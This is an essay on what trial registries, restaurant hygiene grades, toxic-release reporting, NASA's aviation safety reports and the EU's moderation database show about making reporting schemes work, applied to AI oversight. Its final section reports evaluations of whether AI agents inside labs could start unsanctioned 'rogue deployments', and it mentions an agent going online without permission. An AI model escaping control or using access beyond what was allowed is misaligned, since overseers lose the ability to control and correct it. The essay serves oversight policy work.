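A clinical trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, a drug that does nothing will often seem to work. Since 2000 the US government has run ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in which researchers state their main outcome before they know the results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same federal institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered in advance, only 2 (8 percent) found one.

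The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to treat that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent) would have looked successful, which is close to the old rate. The exact number depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that did succeed on their main measure.

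Kaplan and Irvin still say they can't prove registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments could add less benefit, and the institute had taken a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials. But the twelve trials show how registration could have produced most of the drop by itself.

### A grade in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

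Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent and that an A brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B. Inspectors might simply have become more generous, so the most important finding was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. To estimate it, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illness with other digestive disorders:

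effect = (F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

Here F is the change in food-related admissions after grading began, and D is the change in other digestive admissions. The comparison works only if the gaps would have stayed the same without the grades.

Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards probably didn't cause the fall in salmonella that followed them. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected records over a much longer period and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Contaminated eggs from one large ranch seem to have been the main cause. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell faster than Los Angeles's in the year Los Angeles introduced the cards.

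| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. They found a fall of about 24 percent there, compared with about 27 percent in Los Angeles. The original calculation had also left out a comparison the design required. The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues included that comparison and accounted for the outbreak.

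In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their result when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California, but accept that it is not significant when the comparison is with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it would be odd for the rule to work about twice as well in a county without it as in Los Angeles.

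Ho and colleagues didn't challenge the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards may well have changed where people ate. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp, supports this. It found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with others. A prominent warning cut it by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with a warning were less likely to get a second one. None of this shows that fewer people fell ill, the claim that helped persuade nearly 30 places worldwide to adopt grades.

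### Counting toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires manufacturers to disclose publicly each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency and most environmental groups took little interest at first, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits. But *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) found that reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years.

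Some of that fall doesn't reflect less pollution, because a plant can stop reporting a chemical once it handles less than a set amount, even if it still releases some. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that this explains up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same share applied nationally, the 46 percent fall would shrink to about 28 percent.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops in air pollution did not always show up in the air. They also looked at the first digit of each figure. In many natural sets of numbers the first digit is d with probability

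log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. Companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern, which suggests that some plants were guessing or worse.

Even the real cuts in toxic releases may have had another cause. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries and found that their toxic releases fell largely as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Bui could not compare refineries before and after the inventory began, because nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987. But refineries in states with their own targets for toxic chemicals were much cleaner than others, so Bui thinks the inventory most probably worked by giving state and local governments the figures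 they needed to write stricter rules.

### Reports from the cockpit

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided a similar accident that October, but United had shared the warning only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such mistakes but knew they would hesitate to tell the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to collect the reports, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.

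NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has worked since 1976. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and they may phone the pilot for details. NASA then removes everything that identifies the pilot, returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot filed within ten days and the breach was accidental, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years.

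By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but after one about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint and enlarge an X on a closed area of pavement. The director of NASA's reporting system told NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, that NASA had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA gives no estimate of the number of accidents prevented.

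The system's limits became clear in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through the airlines' own confidential scheme in under five years, and others had written to ASRS. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes what the FAA did with this information. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA.

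FAA software had also been flagging risky encounters automatically. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as near collisions. The reviewers mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule rather than whether two aircraft had nearly hit each other.

The airport's controllers knew about the danger. After a near collision in 2013, they proposed moving the helicopter route, and they later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts. The FAA refused, partly because it used that word only for places on the ground. This fits Scott's account of official categories overriding metis, or practical local knowledge, except that the controllers had written theirs down and sent it to the right agency.

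### Nine million entries a day

The European Union's Digital Services Act created a far larger scheme. Whenever an online platform removes or restricts something a user posted, it must send its reasons to a public database. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) counts more than 550 million entries in the first two months. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examines 353 million entries from eight social networks, 23.8 percent of the database, which implies a total of about 1.5 billion entries by then.

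Researchers can use these entries to compare how often platforms use software to make decisions, and whether they delete a post, label it or suspend the account. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals covering six months or more, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the new approach revolutionary by comparison.

The EU's DSA Transparency Database doesn't contain the posts that platforms removed, so nobody can use it to judge whether the removals were right. It also doesn't record how much people posted in total, so the paper *The DSA Transparency Database* divides the number of decisions by the number of logged-in users, a measure it calls useful but faulty. If one network reports twice as many removals per user as another, it may have stricter moderators or users who break the rules more often. A random sample of a thousand posts, with the platform's decision on each, would be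 more useful for judging fairness than a billion entries without the posts.

### Testing the usual explanations

Designers of reporting schemes commonly list five conditions for success: someone needs the information and can act on it, an independent source can confirm it, reporters are protected, the form is short, and officials update the categories. The schemes above provide much stronger evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

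The condition with the strongest support is that someone with power must use the reports. Researchers register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov because major medical journals refuse to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. Guha and colleagues noted that researchers often ignored the duty to report results afterwards, which depended on fines that nobody imposed. In Washington, helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

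Independent checks matter nearly as much. Researchers needed air monitors to show that some of the chemical figures were doubtful, and counts of illness to show that Los Angeles had not proved that grades keep people out of hospital. Readers can easily check a trial's published paper against its original entry because each trial keeps a permanent number. Das and colleagues want permanent numbers for federal AI uses too.

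Protection from punishment is important when people report their own mistakes, as pilots do. Chemical plants had no such protection but filed anyway, because most of their releases were legal and the law required them to report the figures. Protection is also not enough to make people report. Army pilots told investigators that they felt free to raise safety concerns, yet their brigade had filed no reports of near collisions around the airport. Some FAA staff did fear retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired.

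A short form seems to matter less than its supporters think. The scheme that puts a single letter in a window is about as short as a form can be, and its main claimed benefit has not held up. A long form is tolerable if somebody uses it to answer a question people have. The chemical inventory is extremely complicated, but in 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people type in a postcode and see the worst polluters nearby. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members that they would have to start making further cuts.

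Updating the categories helps, but it makes trends harder to measure. The EPA has roughly doubled its original list of about 300 chemicals, and for 2023 it added nine PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). To measure a trend, Graham and Miller had to leave out chemicals that had joined or left the list. Officials can preserve the trend by keeping a core of questions unchanged while they add new ones. The FAA's refusal to mark hotspots over the river shows the risk of never updating.

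AI reporting meets each condition only in part.

| Condition | Where AI reporting meets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A user who can act | Business customers can refuse to buy from a secretive developer | California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but sets no standard for the plan |
| An independent check | An inspector can compare a compute total with the developer's chips | Few outsiders can repeat a company's tests on an unreleased model |
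| Protection for reporters | California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers | A company's report of a failure can help somebody sue it |
| A short form | A compute notice needs little more than one number | A system card can exceed 100 pages |
| Updated categories | The European Commission can change its compute threshold | California's definition of an incident missed the attack on Hugging Face |

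The lack of an independent check seems the most serious of these gaps. Officials can shorten a form or widen a definition by revising the law once, but they need access, equipment and skilled staff to verify a company's answers.

### Slow industries and countable harms

Researchers had years to study each of these schemes and correct mistaken findings. Kaplan and Irvin used trials funded over four decades, and the hospital finding in Los Angeles was reanalysed after 16 years. A kitchen, a refinery or an airliner changes little from one year to the next, so researchers can compare it before and after a rule. But AI developers replace their models within months. If incidents fall after a reporting law begins, the reason may be the law, a better model or a change in what customers ask it to do.

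Deaths, pounds of chemicals and cases of salmonella are also easier to count than the harm from a chatbot's bad advice. The disasters that worry lawmakers most may never have happened, so their number can't fall. Serious accidents are rare in aviation too, and counting close encounters between aircraft is a partial solution. The NTSB wants the FAA to define these encounters by distance and keep a public count, which wouldn't depend on anyone choosing to report. AI developers could similarly search their records for agents that break the restrictions on a test, and publish the number per million runs.

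Measurements of a new rule's effect would need to start before the rule does. Bui couldn't determine what the chemical inventory had achieved because nobody had measured releases before it began. New York's AI law takes effect in January 2027, so measurements for it would need to start before then.

AI also has far fewer companies to check, which is partly an advantage. More than 21,000 facilities supplied chemical data for 2024 (EPA, 2025), and in the inventory's early years officials checked the quality of only about 50 plants' reports in each survey. Perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable AI models, so somebody could visit them all, although that is too few for the statistical methods used on restaurants and refineries.

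### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Visits have begun, with METR running a trial at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. No standard form covers this question, and answering it requires knowledge of the models, the computers they run on and the people watching them.

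The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, an automated summary, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept one going against serious security measures. The first half looks well judged after the summer's break-ins. But the assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI's staff saw an agent get online without permission in late May, too late for an evaluator who had already left to pass on the warning.

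Outsiders can also make longer and closer visits. A tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses, according to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026). METR's website also lists a test of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Working alongside staff lets an outsider ask follow-up questions and learn practical details that nobody has written down.

Evaluators still have to report what they see in a way the public can trust. In the four-company report, METR says companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. This is useful because readers learn whether the missing material matters without seeing it. Officials could ask for the same statement on every redacted safety document.

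Independence is harder to secure. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on trial assessments and given it access and free use of their models, but a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next assessment. NASA can act as a go-between for pilots' reports more easily because the FAA, not the airlines, funds that work. A government could copy this by paying AI evaluators itself and requiring companies to admit them. California's November proposals for independent monitors go some way towards this.

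An embedded evaluator, like NASA, can't order anyone to fix a problem. Controllers at Reagan National worked at the airport every day and warned their superiors about the danger of the helicopter route, but the route stayed where it was. The evaluator therefore needs to report to somebody outside the company who has the power to stop a test or delay a model, and who must answer the warning in writing.
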